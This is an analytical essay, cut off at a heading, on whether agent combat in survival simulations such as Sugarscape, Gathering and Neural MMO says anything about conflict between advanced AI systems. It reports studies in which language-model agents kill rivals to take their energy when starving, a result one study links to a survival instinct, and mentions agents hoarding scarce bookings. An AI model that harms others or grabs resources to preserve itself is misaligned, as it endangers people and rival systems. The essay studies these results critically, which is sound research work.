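# What combat in survival simulations can and cannot show about conflict between advanced AI systems

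## Survival simulations and what their results could be evidence for

A survival simulation is a simulated world in which agents must gather resources to stay active and can harm or remove one another. Each agent is a program that receives a description of its surroundings and returns an action. Social scientists built the best-known early example in the 1990s, and machine-learning researchers have built many more since. The agents often fight. Some readers take this as a hint of how advanced AI systems might treat rivals, while others think it is very weak evidence of that.

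### One step of a simulated world

Most of these worlds are grids of tiles that advance in steps. Some tiles hold food, which slowly grows back. An agent might be low on energy, two tiles from food and right beside another agent. The step begins with an observation, in which the program gives the agent a list or picture of the nearby tiles and whatever the designers chose to disclose about the neighbour. The agent's policy, the rule that maps observations to actions, then picks an action from the action space, the complete set of actions the simulation allows. The agent might move toward the food and collect it on reaching it. Or it might attack the neighbour, in which case the program lowers the neighbour's health or removes it, and often gives the attacker whatever the victim was carrying. The program then deducts the energy each agent uses to stay alive for a step, deletes any agent whose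 health or energy has run out, regrows some food and starts again. *Neural MMO* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2019) uses roughly this sequence in a world modelled on massively multiplayer online games.

Survival simulations use dramatic words for undramatic events. An agent that dies is deleted, and an attack is a request to change another agent's numbers. The effect of an attack also differs between simulations. In the grid world that Masumori and Ikegami (2025) describe in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, an attack kills the target and gives the attacker its energy. In the one that Moroni, Prefumo and colleagues built for *Emergent Kin-Based Behavior in LLM Artificial Societies*, the agent with more sugar nearly always wins, whichever agent attacked, and the loser dies. An attacker can therefore die, and agents cannot see how much sugar a neighbour has. Attack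 rates from two studies may therefore count acts with quite different risks.

### What makes the choices

These grid worlds descend from Sugarscape, which Epstein and Axtell (1996) presented in *Growing Artificial Societies*. Its agents wander a grid in search of sugar, burn some of it at every step, and die when they have none left. They follow fixed rules, including a hand-written rule for combat. *The Specification of Sugarscape* (Kehoe, 2015) restates the model in a formal language because researchers disagreed about what its rules meant. In this version, combat is an optional rule, and a constant caps how much an agent can gain by killing another.

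*Extended Sugarscape model in XL*, a student reimplementation by Klöck with some additions, describes how agents move and fight. Every agent belongs to a tribe. It looks along the four directions of the grid and rules out any site occupied by a member of its own tribe or a wealthier member of another tribe. It scores each remaining site by its sugar (discounted for pollution) plus the wealth of any occupant, and moves to the best one. If a less wealthy member of another tribe is there, the move counts as a fight that the mover wins. Because combat is part of the movement rule, agents can neither discover fighting nor decline it. The modellers did not specify the pattern across the whole population. Under some versions of the rule the tribes settled into separate colonies around their own sugar peaks, and under others one tribe wiped out the other.

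Later worlds replaced the fixed rules with learning agents, whose behaviour is less predictable. A small neural network makes each agent's choices, and it is trained by reward inside the simulation. Reward is the number that training is designed to maximise; in Neural MMO it is one point for every step the agent stays alive. The network starts by acting more or less at random. Over a very large number of lives, the training algorithm adjusts it so that choices which went with longer survival become more likely. Suarez and colleagues tested Neural MMO with up to 100 million agent lifetimes in a week. Their networks had between 50,000 and 100,000 parameters, which is tiny by the standards of language models, and could output only a movement and an attack. When agents like these become good at fighting, the most likely explanation is that fighting, or something close to it, led to more reward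 in that world.

In a language-model agent, a pretrained language model reads a description of the world and chooses actions, with no training in that world. Masumori and Ikegami tell the model in plain English what moving costs in energy, that it will die if its energy drops below zero, and that it can attack and kill other agents to get their energy. The model replies with a movement, an optional gift of energy, an optional attack, a message to its neighbours and a note for its memory, which holds only the last three steps. In Moroni and colleagues' simulation, a program extracts the action from the model's reply and keeps the agent in place if the reply contains no valid move. The model stays the same throughout the run, and only the text it reads changes.

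The same number of attacks means different things for different kinds of agent. With learning agents, it is mainly evidence about what a training process produces under a given reward. With language-model agents, it is evidence about how an existing model, which people also use for other work, responds to a particular predicament described in a particular way.

### Why anyone looks to such worlds

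Researchers use simulations to study conflict between advanced AI systems mainly because there are few real cases from which to learn how often it happens or what causes it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines conflict as a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals, which covers far more than fighting over food. It reported that groups of advanced AI agents were already trading assets and recommending actions to military commanders, but that such systems were still relatively rare and often ran in highly controlled settings such as automated warehouses. The paper therefore calls for more open-ended simulations and for studies of how well simulations match real deployments.

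Another reason to use simulations is that an agent's behaviour depends on everything that has happened to it so far, including what other agents have done and said, and no tester can try out all those histories one prompt at a time. For this reason, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment, though they also list many ways in which it can mislead. Their report, for the Australian non-profit Gradient Institute, covers only agents that a single organisation controls, but the point about histories seems to apply at least as strongly to rivals with separate owners.

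### When a test is valid

Reid and colleagues also set out several senses in which a test can be valid, and three of them matter for combat results.

External validity is the degree to which a result holds outside the setting that produced it. For example, an agent might act greedily in a stylised prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each side gains by betraying the other although both would do better if neither did. The same agent might also be greedy in a complicated real negotiation over resources, but the game alone cannot show whether it would be.

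Construct validity is the degree to which a measurement captures what it is said to measure. A benchmark for coordination might, for instance, count messages expressing agreement, but agents could agree often and still accomplish nothing together. Survival simulations have the same problem when a count of attacks is used to measure aggression. The raw count rises if agents meet more often, so Moroni and colleagues divide the number of attacks by the number of opportunities to attack. This is a clear improvement, but the ratio still counts an unprovoked killing and a blow struck in self-defence as the same event.

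Criterion validity is the degree to which a test score agrees with a known real outcome. For example, a score on basic coding tasks has criterion validity to the extent that it predicts success on the harder tasks that matter after deployment, which one can check by deploying the agent. This check is mostly unavailable for combat results because there is no body of recorded conflicts between advanced AI systems to compare an attack rate with, which is also why people build the simulations.

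### Four claims that a combat result might support

What a fight in a simulation is evidence for depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team puts forty language-model agents in a grid world and runs the simulation fifty times with plentiful food and fifty times with scarce food. The team doesn't instruct the agents to attack. One agent attacks the other in 3 of every 100 meetings when food is plentiful and in 12 of every 100 when it is scarce.

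The conclusion that needs the least evidence is that agents of some kind can come to fight without being told to. One run could establish this, provided that the team has ruled out a bug in the program that reads the agents' replies and a hint in the instructions that amounts to telling them to fight. That would refute the view that such agents never attack unless asked.

A direction claim is a claim that changing a condition, here the food supply, raises or lowers fighting. To support one, the team needs to compare the two conditions, with enough runs to tell the difference from chance, and to be confident that nothing except the food changed. The difference should also survive changes that ought not to matter. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026), a review of the use of language models to simulate human societies, requires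 even exploratory work to show that a pattern holds across random seeds, reworded prompts and different models. If scarcity raises fighting under one wording of the prompt but not under another, the team has learned that the effect depends on the wording.

A rate claim is a claim that fighting will occur with a certain frequency. As a description of the simulation, 12 in 100 is a measurement. As a forecast about deployed systems, it is reliable only if the simulated world resembles the real one in everything that affects the number, including how scarce resources are, what else the agents can do, whom they meet and what an attack costs them. Suppose the team lets the agents trade, and the two figures fall to 0.5 and 2. Scarcity still quadruples the fighting, so the direction claim holds, but the forecast of 12 was too high by a factor of six. Taillandier and colleagues draw a similar line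 for simulated human societies. They find exploratory use defensible under certain conditions, but precise numerical prediction from unconstrained language models unsupported. Their worry is largely that a language model is a poor stand-in for a person, whereas a language-model agent in a survival simulation may be the same model that somebody later deploys. That removes one source of error, but not the mismatch between the simulated world and the real one.

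The strongest of the four is a disposition claim, that a system is also inclined to fight in other settings. Even a correct attack rate for one setting does not establish this. The team would have to place the same model in situations that have little in common with a food grid, such as a negotiation or a shared computing budget, and find that it chooses the equivalent of an attack there as well. It would also have to separate the model's own tendencies from behavior that the situation would produce in almost any model. The claim hardly applies to learning agents of the Neural MMO type, since a network that can output only a grid move and a type of attack cannot act anywhere else. One can still ask whether the training method would produce agents that fight in other worlds, but that is a question about the method.

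### What the builders claimed, and how readers differ

Most of the people who built these simulations were not studying AI conflict. Epstein and Axtell wanted to explain how human social structures arise from individuals who follow simple local rules. Suarez and colleagues wanted a platform that captured some important properties of life on Earth. They mainly found that larger populations pushed agents to explore more of the map, and that populations with separate networks spread into different regions and so avoided competing with each other. They hoped that others would use the platform to study niches, cooperation and coevolution. They did not present the combat as a forecast about advanced AI, and treating it as one requires a further inference. Moroni and colleagues asked a question from evolutionary biology, whether language-model agents would direct more aggression at genetically distant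 neighbours if the prompt told them that genetic distance increases aggression.

Masumori and Ikegami are the exception in tying their results to AI safety. In trials with two nearly exhausted agents and no food, GPT-4o attacked 83.3 percent of the time. They suggest that models absorb survival-oriented habits of reasoning from human text, which is a disposition claim. They also make a direction claim about scale, arguing that the problem may grow as systems become more sophisticated, on the grounds that larger models behaved more aggressively. Their trials support the possibility claim well, provided that a prompt naming killing as a way to get energy is not an instruction to kill. The disposition and direction claims are much less secure, because GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which they count among the larger models, never attacked in those trials, and all the evidence on attacks comes from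 variants of one grid world. Masumori and Ikegami leave open whether the behaviour reflects genuine goals or sophisticated pattern matching.

Readers interpret results like these in roughly three ways. Some think agents learn to fight when resources run short, and so see simulated combat as an early sign of how advanced systems might treat their rivals. Others attribute the fighting to the designers, who decide which actions exist and how each one is rewarded, so that different rules would produce different behaviour. A third group argues that because fighting destroys things the two sides could have divided, agents able to make and keep a deal would usually prefer one. They conclude that combat among agents with no means of making a deal is a poor guide to the behaviour of agents that can make one.

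## The view that scarcity teaches agents to fight

Agents can be expected to attack when designers reward them for it. Combat is more worrying when agents are rewarded only for collecting food and still learn to remove each other as food runs short. The fighting is a by-product of an ordinary goal that doesn't concern rivals, so one would expect something like it wherever agents with such a goal face a shortage and can get rid of a competitor. This is the strongest case for reading simulated combat as a warning.

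Some researchers already describe real AI agents in these terms. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) treats conflict as a natural result of individual objectives clashing over limited resources, and gives the example of agents monopolising appointment slots for well-resourced users. Hammond and colleagues imagine an AI assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so its user can decide later. Nobody gets hurt in either example, but in both an agent gains by keeping others from something scarce.

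The best evidence that learning alone can produce such behaviour is *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), in which Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained small neural networks from scratch in two simple games. The work is old for the field, and its agents have little in common with today's language models, but Hammond and colleagues still cite it when they discuss how AI systems might share resources.

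### The Gathering experiment

In the first game, Gathering, two agents collect apples on a shared grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed number of steps. An agent can step forward, back, left or right, turn left or right, stand still, or fire a beam straight ahead. An agent hit twice disappears for a set time. Hitting a rival earns no reward, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself for a while. Gathering is milder than most survival simulations, since its agents cannot starve and always come back.

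Each agent sees the area up to 15 squares ahead and 10 to either side, and has its own network with two hidden layers of 32 units. For the current situation s, the network outputs a number Q(s, a) for each action a, which estimates the total reward to come if the agent takes that action. The agent picks the action with the highest estimate, apart from a share of random choices that falls from 100 percent to 10 percent during training. Training then nudges the estimates toward what happened:

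Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the situation that followed, and α sets the size of the update. The discount factor γ sets how much later rewards count, and its default value of 0.99 reduces a reward by 1 percent for each step of delay. Because r is zero when an agent fires, the estimate for firing can rise only through the γ term, so firing must tend to lead to situations where the agent collects more apples.

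Leibo and colleagues varied how fast the apples return and how long a tagged agent stays out. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination, then measured how often the agents fired per unit of time that both were in play. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer or removals were longer. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed the firing rate, it almost always raised it.

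A simple calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why both settings would matter. Suppose an agent can pick up at most 20 apples in 100 steps. If the map produces 40 or more in that time, two agents can both collect at full speed, and neither gains from removing the other. If the map produces only 10, the agents get about 5 each, and one that removes its rival for 100 steps gains about 5 more. If chasing and hitting the rival takes 20 steps, the attacker misses about 1 apple and still comes out ahead. If the rival came back after 10 steps, the attacker would gain only half an apple and still miss about 1.

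Leibo and colleagues call the removal time the "conflict cost", which can mislead. A longer removal hurts the agent that gets hit, but it also gives the other agent more to gain from hitting, so a higher conflict cost led to more conflict.

### How the authors found a prisoner's dilemma in the game

The warning would be weaker if fighting only moved apples from one agent to the other. To find out whether fighting leaves both agents worse off, Leibo and colleagues asked whether Gathering is a social dilemma, a situation in which individual incentives conflict with the common good.

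Game theorists describe such situations with four payoffs. Each player gets R if both cooperate and P if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets T and the cooperator gets S. The situation is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have at least one reason to defect. The reason can be greed (T > R, so exploiting a cooperator beats cooperating with it) or fear (P > S, so defecting is the better reply to a defector). The prisoner's dilemma has both. Payoffs of R = 3, P = 1, T = 4 and S = 0 meet every condition.

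Gathering has no action called "cooperate", so the researchers had to estimate the four payoffs from play. They treated policies trained with plentiful apples and short removals as cooperators, and policies trained with scarce apples and long removals as defectors. For each combination of apple supply and removal time, they played these policies against each other in every pairing, repeating 1,000-step episodes until the average rewards settled. Some combinations produced no dilemma, and most of the rest produced a prisoner's dilemma.

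In the game, greed is the temptation to remove the rival and collect all the apples. Fear comes from what happens to an agent that never fires when its rival does. Two aggressive agents tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one never does. Two fighters still collect less than two agents that leave each other alone, so the result looks like a warning about conflict and not only about theft.

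Still, no agent in training chose between these two policies. Each agent learned its behaviour one step at a time in a single environment, and the authors compared the finished policies afterwards. The payoffs when the two policies meet form a prisoner's dilemma, but this doesn't show that the agents learned to fight because they recognised one.

### Patience, memory and network size

The same paper changed the agents as well as the game, and it included a second game, Wolfpack. In it, two agents play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf touches the prey, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. The uncooperative behaviour is hunting alone. Agents hunted together more when the bonus for a joint capture was larger and when the distance that counted as "together" was longer. Some agents met first and then hunted, while others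 found the prey and waited for their partner.

In both games, agents that discounted the future less cooperated less. In Gathering, this is probably because firing takes time now and yields more apples only later. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99, an apple collected 25 steps later keeps about 78 percent of its value. With γ at 0.9 (chosen here for illustration), it would keep about 7 percent, and agents would have little reason to fire at a rival. When apples were very plentiful, even patient agents did not learn to fight.

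Patient agents attacked more in Gathering, but Hammond and colleagues cite work in which caring more about future rewards improved cooperation in dilemmas of this kind. The usual argument is that a patient agent has more to lose from retaliation. I think the two findings are compatible because the benefit of defecting arrives at different times. Patience discourages betrayal when the gain comes at once and the punishment later, but in Gathering the loss comes at once and the gain later, so patience makes an attack more attractive.

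Agents that learned from a larger stored batch of recent experience, however, defected less in both games. Leibo and colleagues suggest that more experience of the other agent helps with dodging more than with aiming, and that in Wolfpack it gives the wolves more chances to learn to hunt together.

The most discussed result about the agents themselves concerns the size of their neural networks, which the researchers treat as a rough proxy for cognitive capacity. Agents with larger networks fired more in Gathering and cooperated more in Wolfpack. *Understanding Agent Cooperation* (Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues, 2017), a plain-language account of the work, reports that the Gathering result held however the researchers varied the scarcity of apples.

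Extra network capacity has different effects in the games because different behaviours are hard to learn in each. Collecting apples peacefully hardly depends on what the other agent does, whereas hitting a moving rival twice takes aim and timing. A small network may be too limited to learn to fight well. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easy and coordinating with a partner is hard, so larger networks use their extra capacity to cooperate.

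So this experiment does not support the general claim that more capable agents fight more. Whether they do depends on which game better models the situation. Gathering is the better model when attacking takes more skill than leaving others alone, as with breaking into a well-defended computer system. Wolfpack is the better model when working together takes more skill than acting alone, as in a joint project whose members must keep track of one another's work. Rivalry between advanced AI systems probably has elements of both.

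Another reason not to extrapolate from network size is that the effect depends on a small network having trouble learning one of the two behaviours. Once a system can easily do either, extra capacity should stop mattering in this way, and the choice would depend on which behaviour earns more reward. Advanced AI systems might well be past that point for many kinds of attack and many kinds of cooperation. If so, we can infer little about them from the curves for two sizes of tiny network.

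### What kind of agent the experiment models

Leibo and colleagues say explicitly that their agents have a form of bounded rationality. Each agent learns as if the other were part of the environment. It registers that the environment keeps changing, but does not take into account that the other agent is learning too. A Gathering agent therefore cannot work out that firing now will teach its rival to fire back later.

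They also say the model covers only cooperation that arises by habit, not by conscious deliberation, because their learning method is a leading candidate theory of how animals form habits. Their plain-language account instead describes the trained agents as an approximation to the rational agent of economics. The first description seems right to me, because an economist's rational agent would think about how its opponent will respond, and these agents do not.

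The experiment shows that an agent can end up fighting without a plan or a theory of its rival. An advanced system that can deliberate might avoid the fight by foreseeing that both sides would lose, or it might discover a profitable attack much sooner than trial and error would. The experiment cannot show which is more likely because its agents do not deliberate.

### Does firing the beam measure aggression?

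The authors use the rate of firing as a proxy for the tendency to defect, but there are at least three reasons to doubt that it measures this tendency.

An agent waiting for apples to grow back has little else to do, and firing a shot takes only one step. Firing might therefore rise with scarcity partly because agents have idle time, even if few shots hit anyone. The measure counts hits and misses equally.

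The second problem is with dividing by the time both agents are in play, which long removals shorten. If the count includes shots an agent fires while its rival is away, long removals would raise the rate even if agents treated each other no differently. The paper's description leaves unclear which shots the authors counted.

Finally, agents can fire to protect something. *SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides newer games of the same family. In one of them, patches of apples lie inside rooms with a single entrance, and an agent can stand guard and use its beam to keep others out. Apples there grow back more slowly when few are left nearby, so a guard who excludes greedy neighbours could preserve the supply. Guo and colleagues measure cooperation in that game by the number of apples that remain, not by beam shots.

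The payoff analysis addresses part of this worry. Wherever Gathering was a social dilemma, a peaceful policy did worse against an aggressive one than against another peaceful one, so the policies that fired often were harming their opponents. But the analysis covers only policies from the two extremes. For settings in between, counts of completed removals would be useful alongside counts of shots.

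### Newer versions of the experiment

Researchers have kept using these games, but mostly to ask other questions. Guo and colleagues built nine games, not including Gathering, mainly to make training faster, and report a speed-up of at least 50 times over an earlier suite.

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Gallego, 2026) returns to Gathering most directly, replacing the trained networks with programs written by language models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro received a description of the game and wrote a Python function that chooses an agent's action. Ten agents then played using that function, and the model revised it three times based on the results. In one condition, the model received only the average reward per agent as feedback. In the other, it also received scores for efficiency, equality, sustainability and peace, where peace is the average number of agents in play at each step. Both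 conditions instructed the model to maximise reward per agent.

With reward alone, a representative program divided the map into strips and included a detailed combat routine. An agent always took a shot that would remove a rival, chased any rival within 8 squares that it had already hit once, and fled when one more hit would remove the agent itself. With the extra scores, the model wrote a program that assigned every square to the nearest agent and never fired.

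This contrast supports only limited conclusions. The prompt in both conditions offered ready-made functions for finding opponents and aiming the beam, including one named for "exploitative" action. The extra scores came with a note that higher peace means less aggression, so the model may have been responding to the wording. Gallego argues that combat wastes actions, but the average difference in apples collected was small. With Claude's programs, all ten agents together collected 3.47 apples per step with reward alone and 3.53 with the extra scores. With Gemini's, they collected 4.58 and 4.59.

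A more basic problem is that all ten agents run the same program, and the model that writes it is given their average reward. An attack takes one gatherer out of play for the benefit of another, so it does little to raise the average. Gallego's follow-up, *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026), acknowledges that sharing one program turns the dilemma into a problem of joint coordination, so peace among the agents is not evidence that self-interested rivals would stay peaceful. In that study a coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, rewrote the prompts and tools that the program-writing model received. Its advice for Gathering, now with four agents, was in part that agents sharing one program should never fire. Both studies also kept the regrowth time of the apples fixed, so neither tests the effect of scarcity.

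In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs to play three social dilemmas, prompting them to take either a collective or a selfish attitude. The programs then competed in a process that imitates cultural evolution, in which successful ones spread. In larger groups, selfish programs came to dominate and everyone did badly. Because the prompt asked for selfishness, the study shows only that selfish programs can win out once they exist. It doesn't measure how often models would write them without being asked.

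*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) does vary scarcity, although its agents cannot attack. Seven agents, most of them running different small language models, decided at each step whether to use a shared resource such as a charging station. The resource's capacity ranged from one to six agents, and it overloaded when more agents tried to use it than it could serve. The more sophisticated populations, which had a mix of models and a simple form of learning, overloaded it more often than the simplest population when it could serve fewer than about half the agents, and less often when it could serve more than that.

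This failure differs from fighting. The comparison also favours the simplest agents, because Johnson set each of them to try for the resource with a probability equal to capacity divided by population, which makes average demand equal supply. Even so, the results resemble those in Gathering and Wolfpack, in that extra sophistication helped in one situation and did harm in another.

### Which claims the evidence reaches

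The 2017 experiment shows that learning agents can come to fight without being told to, since agents rewarded only for apples learned to remove each other. It does not show that they have a general disposition to fight, because a trained Gathering network, like one from Neural MMO, cannot act outside its own game. It also does not show how often any real system would fight. The researchers varied the regrowth and removal times to see what would change, and the rate of firing under those settings has no counterpart outside the game.

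I think the claim that scarcity makes agents more aggressive holds within Gathering. The effect appeared at both network sizes and vanished when apples were so plentiful that an agent gained nothing from a rival's absence, which fits a simple explanation based on that gain. The doubts about counting shots affect the size of the effect more than whether it exists. But the evidence comes from one game and one learning method, and none of the newer studies above varies the supply of apples while separate agents compete for them. The game's designers also gave agents a beam to fire, with no penalty for using it except lost time.

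## The view that the rules of the game produce the fighting

In Gathering, hitting a rival earns no reward, so agents had to learn by trial and error that removing one was worth the effort. In the first Neural MMO (2019), an attack feeds the attacker directly. Neural MMO is the best example for the view that simulated combat reflects the designers more than the agents, because Suarez and colleagues published the numbers and explained the purpose of one of the rules.

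Suarez and colleagues also wanted conflict in the game. In their notes on the original code, they call games of this kind the best proxy for the real world among human games, and one of the features they list in support is "ad-hoc high stakes single and team based conflict". They intended competition to push agents into learning complicated skills. That is a sensible way to build a training ground, but it means the combat is partly there by design.

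### What a kill pays

An agent in Neural MMO starts with 10 health, 32 food and 32 water, and loses 1 food and 1 water per tick, or time step. An agent that runs out of food or water soon loses its health and dies. Agents get 5 food by stepping on a forest tile, which then stays bare until it regrows, and get water by standing next to a water tile. The only reward is 1 point for each tick alive, so a kill earns nothing in itself.

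Agents can attack in melee, range or mage style. A melee hit does 10 damage. Each point of damage also moves one food and one water from the victim to the attacker, a transfer that Suarez and colleagues call "an incentive to engage in combat".

One melee hit kills an agent at full health and yields up to 10 food and 10 water, though a starving victim has less to take. The attacker uses one of each per tick, so this supplies it for about ten more ticks, which is worth about 10 points of reward. To get the same from the land, it would have to reach two forest tiles and then make a separate trip to water.

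Attacking also takes no extra time. In their announcement of the game, Suarez and colleagues describe each agent's output as one movement and one attack per tick, so an agent on its way to a forest tile can strike a neighbour without slowing down. But in MAgent2, a library of simulations with many agents, an agent can either move or attack in a given step, according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Concepts*. Firing the beam in Gathering also uses up a step.

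This sum does not include the victim's loss. If the victim would have lived another 40 ticks, the killing destroys 40 ticks of life and creates about 10, but the training algorithm credits each agent's actions only with that agent's own lifetime. Agents in the same population share one network, so the network also learns from the victim's death. It can learn to dodge or to strike sooner, but nothing in the victim's record links the early death to a choice to spare another agent.

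### Where scarcity enters the sum

A year later, the designers changed the reward to −1 at death and 0 at every other tick. Suarez, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Neural MMO v1.3*, also give the discount factor, 0.95, which makes a death further off count for less. If an agent is going to die in T ticks, its expected total is

−0.95^T

If a kill postpones death by ten ticks and changes nothing else, the total for an agent 5 ticks from death improves from about −0.77 to −0.46, a gain of 0.31. For an agent 32 ticks from death, the total improves from about −0.19 to −0.12, a gain of 0.08. The starving agent gains about four times as much from the same kill. These figures follow from the formula, but Suarez and colleagues do not report them.

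The rules of Neural MMO let agents get food by killing rivals, so one would expect hungry agents to fight more, as the scarcity view also predicts. Fighting that rises with hunger in Neural MMO is therefore compatible with both views, and it cannot show what hungry agents would do in a world where killing a rival provides no food.

Sugarscape and Masumori and Ikegami's grid world also give the victim's supplies to the winner. The instructions for Masumori and Ikegami's language-model agents mention this, so the agents don't have to discover it.

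### The missing option to hold fire

The list of movements in the 2019 game includes "pass", which leaves the agent where it is. The list of attacks has only the three styles, with no option not to attack. In the main experiments, the program also picked the target, always the agent with the lowest health, so the network chose only the style of attack.

It is unclear from the 2019 paper and its supplement whether an agent could choose not to attack a rival in range. The program ignored attack choices in the runs that studied foraging alone, so the question arises only for the runs with combat. If the attack styles differed in reach, an agent might have been able to hold back indirectly by choosing one that could not reach the target, but a neighbour on the next tile would probably have been within reach of all three.

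Later versions changed this slowly. In 2020, agents still submitted one movement and one attack per tick. *The Neural MMO Platform for Massively Multiagent Research* (Suarez, Du and colleagues, 2021) lets the agent choose its target from all the agents it can see. An agent sees seven tiles in each direction, so it could perhaps avoid hurting a neighbour by aiming at an agent too far away to hit. The list of attack styles still had no entry for "none". According to an early version of Neural MMO's *Game Wiki*, the online guide to the rules, agents may take any, all or none of the available actions, but its list of targets has no entry for "none" either. The list in the current version, which covers Neural MMO 2.0, has one, called a "no-action flag".

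If the program carried out an attack whenever a rival came within range, the number of attacks in the early combat results mostly measured how often agents came near each other. That would cast doubt, for this game, on even the weakest claim one might draw, that agents can come to fight without being told to, because the interface would have made them attack. Gathering does not have this problem, since its agents could always do something other than fire.

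Even with automatic attacks, agents could still learn to fight in the sense of learning where to stand for a good attack. Suarez and colleagues placed a hypothetical second agent at each position around a trained agent and used the trained agent's network to estimate its future reward in each case. Agents that had only foraged learned to avoid a ring of positions around themselves. As agents learned combat, the estimates began to reflect effective distances and angles of approach.

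Because the program fixed the target, the agents also could not choose whom to attack. They could observe their neighbours' health, food, water and position, so a network free to choose might have attacked the neighbour with the most food, struck back at whoever had just hit it, or spared agents of its own population. An observer watching a recording might conclude that the agents had learned to prey on the weak, when the designers had written that into the program.

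### Death, immunity and a strong melee attack

Agents killed in Neural MMO never return, unlike agents tagged in Gathering, so an attacker never has to face the same victim again. Permanent death also makes losing a fight worse, since a dead agent earns no more reward. By itself, it favours agents that expect to strike first, but it doesn't clearly favour attacking in general.

Removing a rival also reduces competition for food, which is the only benefit of a hit in Gathering. In Neural MMO this benefit is probably small and local. The 2020 version adds one agent per tick until the population returns to its cap of 128, so a dead competitor is soon replaced, though the replacement appears in the entry area, which may be far from the killer. If the earlier version worked the same way, most of the benefit of a kill would have come from the stolen food and water.

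New agents cannot be attacked for their first 15 ticks. Without this rule, an agent could wait by the entry area and kill newcomers while they still carried nearly everything they started with. The rule delays these attacks but doesn't remove the incentive for them. A newcomer that has eaten and drunk nothing for 15 ticks still has 17 food and 17 water, so a melee hit can take the full 10 of each.

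Suarez and colleagues justified such protections in 2020 on the grounds that large battles where players enter are undesirable in online games. On a newer map, agents could attack only those of a similar combat level and were safe in a small central region with little or no food. Further out, there was more food but the neighbours were more dangerous. The researchers adjusted the amount and location of fighting until the game worked well. Neural MMO's later default settings protect newcomers for 20 ticks by barring older agents from attacking younger ones. As worded, the rule would let two newcomers fight each other.

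Then there is the melee attack, which Suarez and colleagues describe as "intentionally overpowered". Because one hit kills, the victim has no chance to reply. With a weaker attack, a fight would last several ticks, and the victim could hit back and recover some of its food by the same transfer rule. The attacker would take on more risk for the same prize. (An advantage to striking first also makes peaceful deals harder to keep, a problem that belongs to the theory of bargaining.)

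The later settings change the payoffs considerably. All three combat styles now do 30 damage by default, and the wiki gives agents 100 health, so killing an unarmoured agent takes four ordinary hits. The wiki's combat rules mention no theft of food or water, so a killer apparently gets neither. Walking onto a single foliage tile restores food to 100, which lasts 20 ticks and is more than a killer got in 2019. In the wiki's worked example of a fight, the target drinks a potion and escapes, and the attacker gives up with its own health low.

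### The 2021 baselines

The 2021 paper comes close to an experiment on the rules because it reports results for agents with and without combat under the same reward, −1 for dying. The small maps have 128 by 128 tiles and at most 256 agents, and the large ones have 1,024 by 1,024 tiles and at most 1,024 agents. Suarez and colleagues tested both neural networks trained in the game and bots that followed hand-written rules. Every agent played against copies of itself.

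| Agents | Average lifetime in ticks, small maps | Average lifetime in ticks, large maps |
|---|---|---|
| Neural, foraging only | 132.14 | 356.13 |
| Neural, with combat | 51.86 | 57.12 |
| Scripted, foraging only | 252.38 | 3,224.31 |
| Scripted, with combat | 76.52 | 426.44 |

The trained agents with combat lived about 61 percent shorter lives than the foragers on small maps and 84 percent shorter on large ones. The effect is even clearer in the scripted bots, because the combat bot has the same foraging logic as the foraging bot plus the ability to fight, and it still dies much sooner. Suarez and colleagues explain that fighters face copies of themselves, so each one gains an ability but also faces more dangerous rivals. During training, the average lifetime rose while the networks learned to forage and fell once they learned to fight.

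The results table also gives the average number of other agents each agent killed, which was 1.00 for trained fighters on small maps and 0.96 on large ones. Each kill has one killer and one victim, so among copies of the same agent, an average of about one kill each means that nearly every agent was killed by another and hardly any starved. The count can't be exact, since one set of fighters averaged 1.01 when moved to an unfamiliar map size. The scripted fighters averaged about 0.7.

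Fighters do far better than foragers when the two share a world, even though a population of foragers lives longer than a population of fighters. Suarez and colleagues also ran tournaments that put different kinds of agent in the same world and rated them by the reward they earned. They fixed the scripted combat bot's rating at 1500, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning 95 percent of the time. The scripted foraging bot scored 900.

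This resembles the prisoner's dilemma that Leibo and colleagues found in Gathering. The published numbers don't quite establish one, because a rating measures who does better in a mixed world, not how long each lives. Getting the missing payoffs would require recording the lifetimes of a lone fighter among foragers and a lone forager among fighters.

Suarez and colleagues write that their agents learned "without any direct reward or incentive for anything but survival". This is accurate about the reward, but the agents did have incentives to fight. By the paper's own account, combat lets agents take other agents' resources and reduce the competition, and fighting also raises an agent's combat skills. The disagreement between the rules view and the scarcity view is largely about this distinction between reward and incentive. What helps an agent survive depends on everything else the designers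 decided, even though a reward for survival sounds neutral, and perhaps like something any advanced system would have in some form.

Designers sometimes rewarded fighting directly. When Suarez and colleagues tried teams of four in 2021, the agents learned nothing significant until the researchers turned off combat between teammates and added a reward for attacking other agents. The teams then split into pairs that fought other pairs. The settings for AIcrowd's public *IJCAI 2022* contest include a task worth 4.0 points for an agent's first kill of another player. Neural MMO 2.0 assigns some teams the task of inflicting damage or eliminating the team next to them. Attack counts from these set-ups are very weak evidence of whether agents fight unprompted.

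### Replies to the rules view

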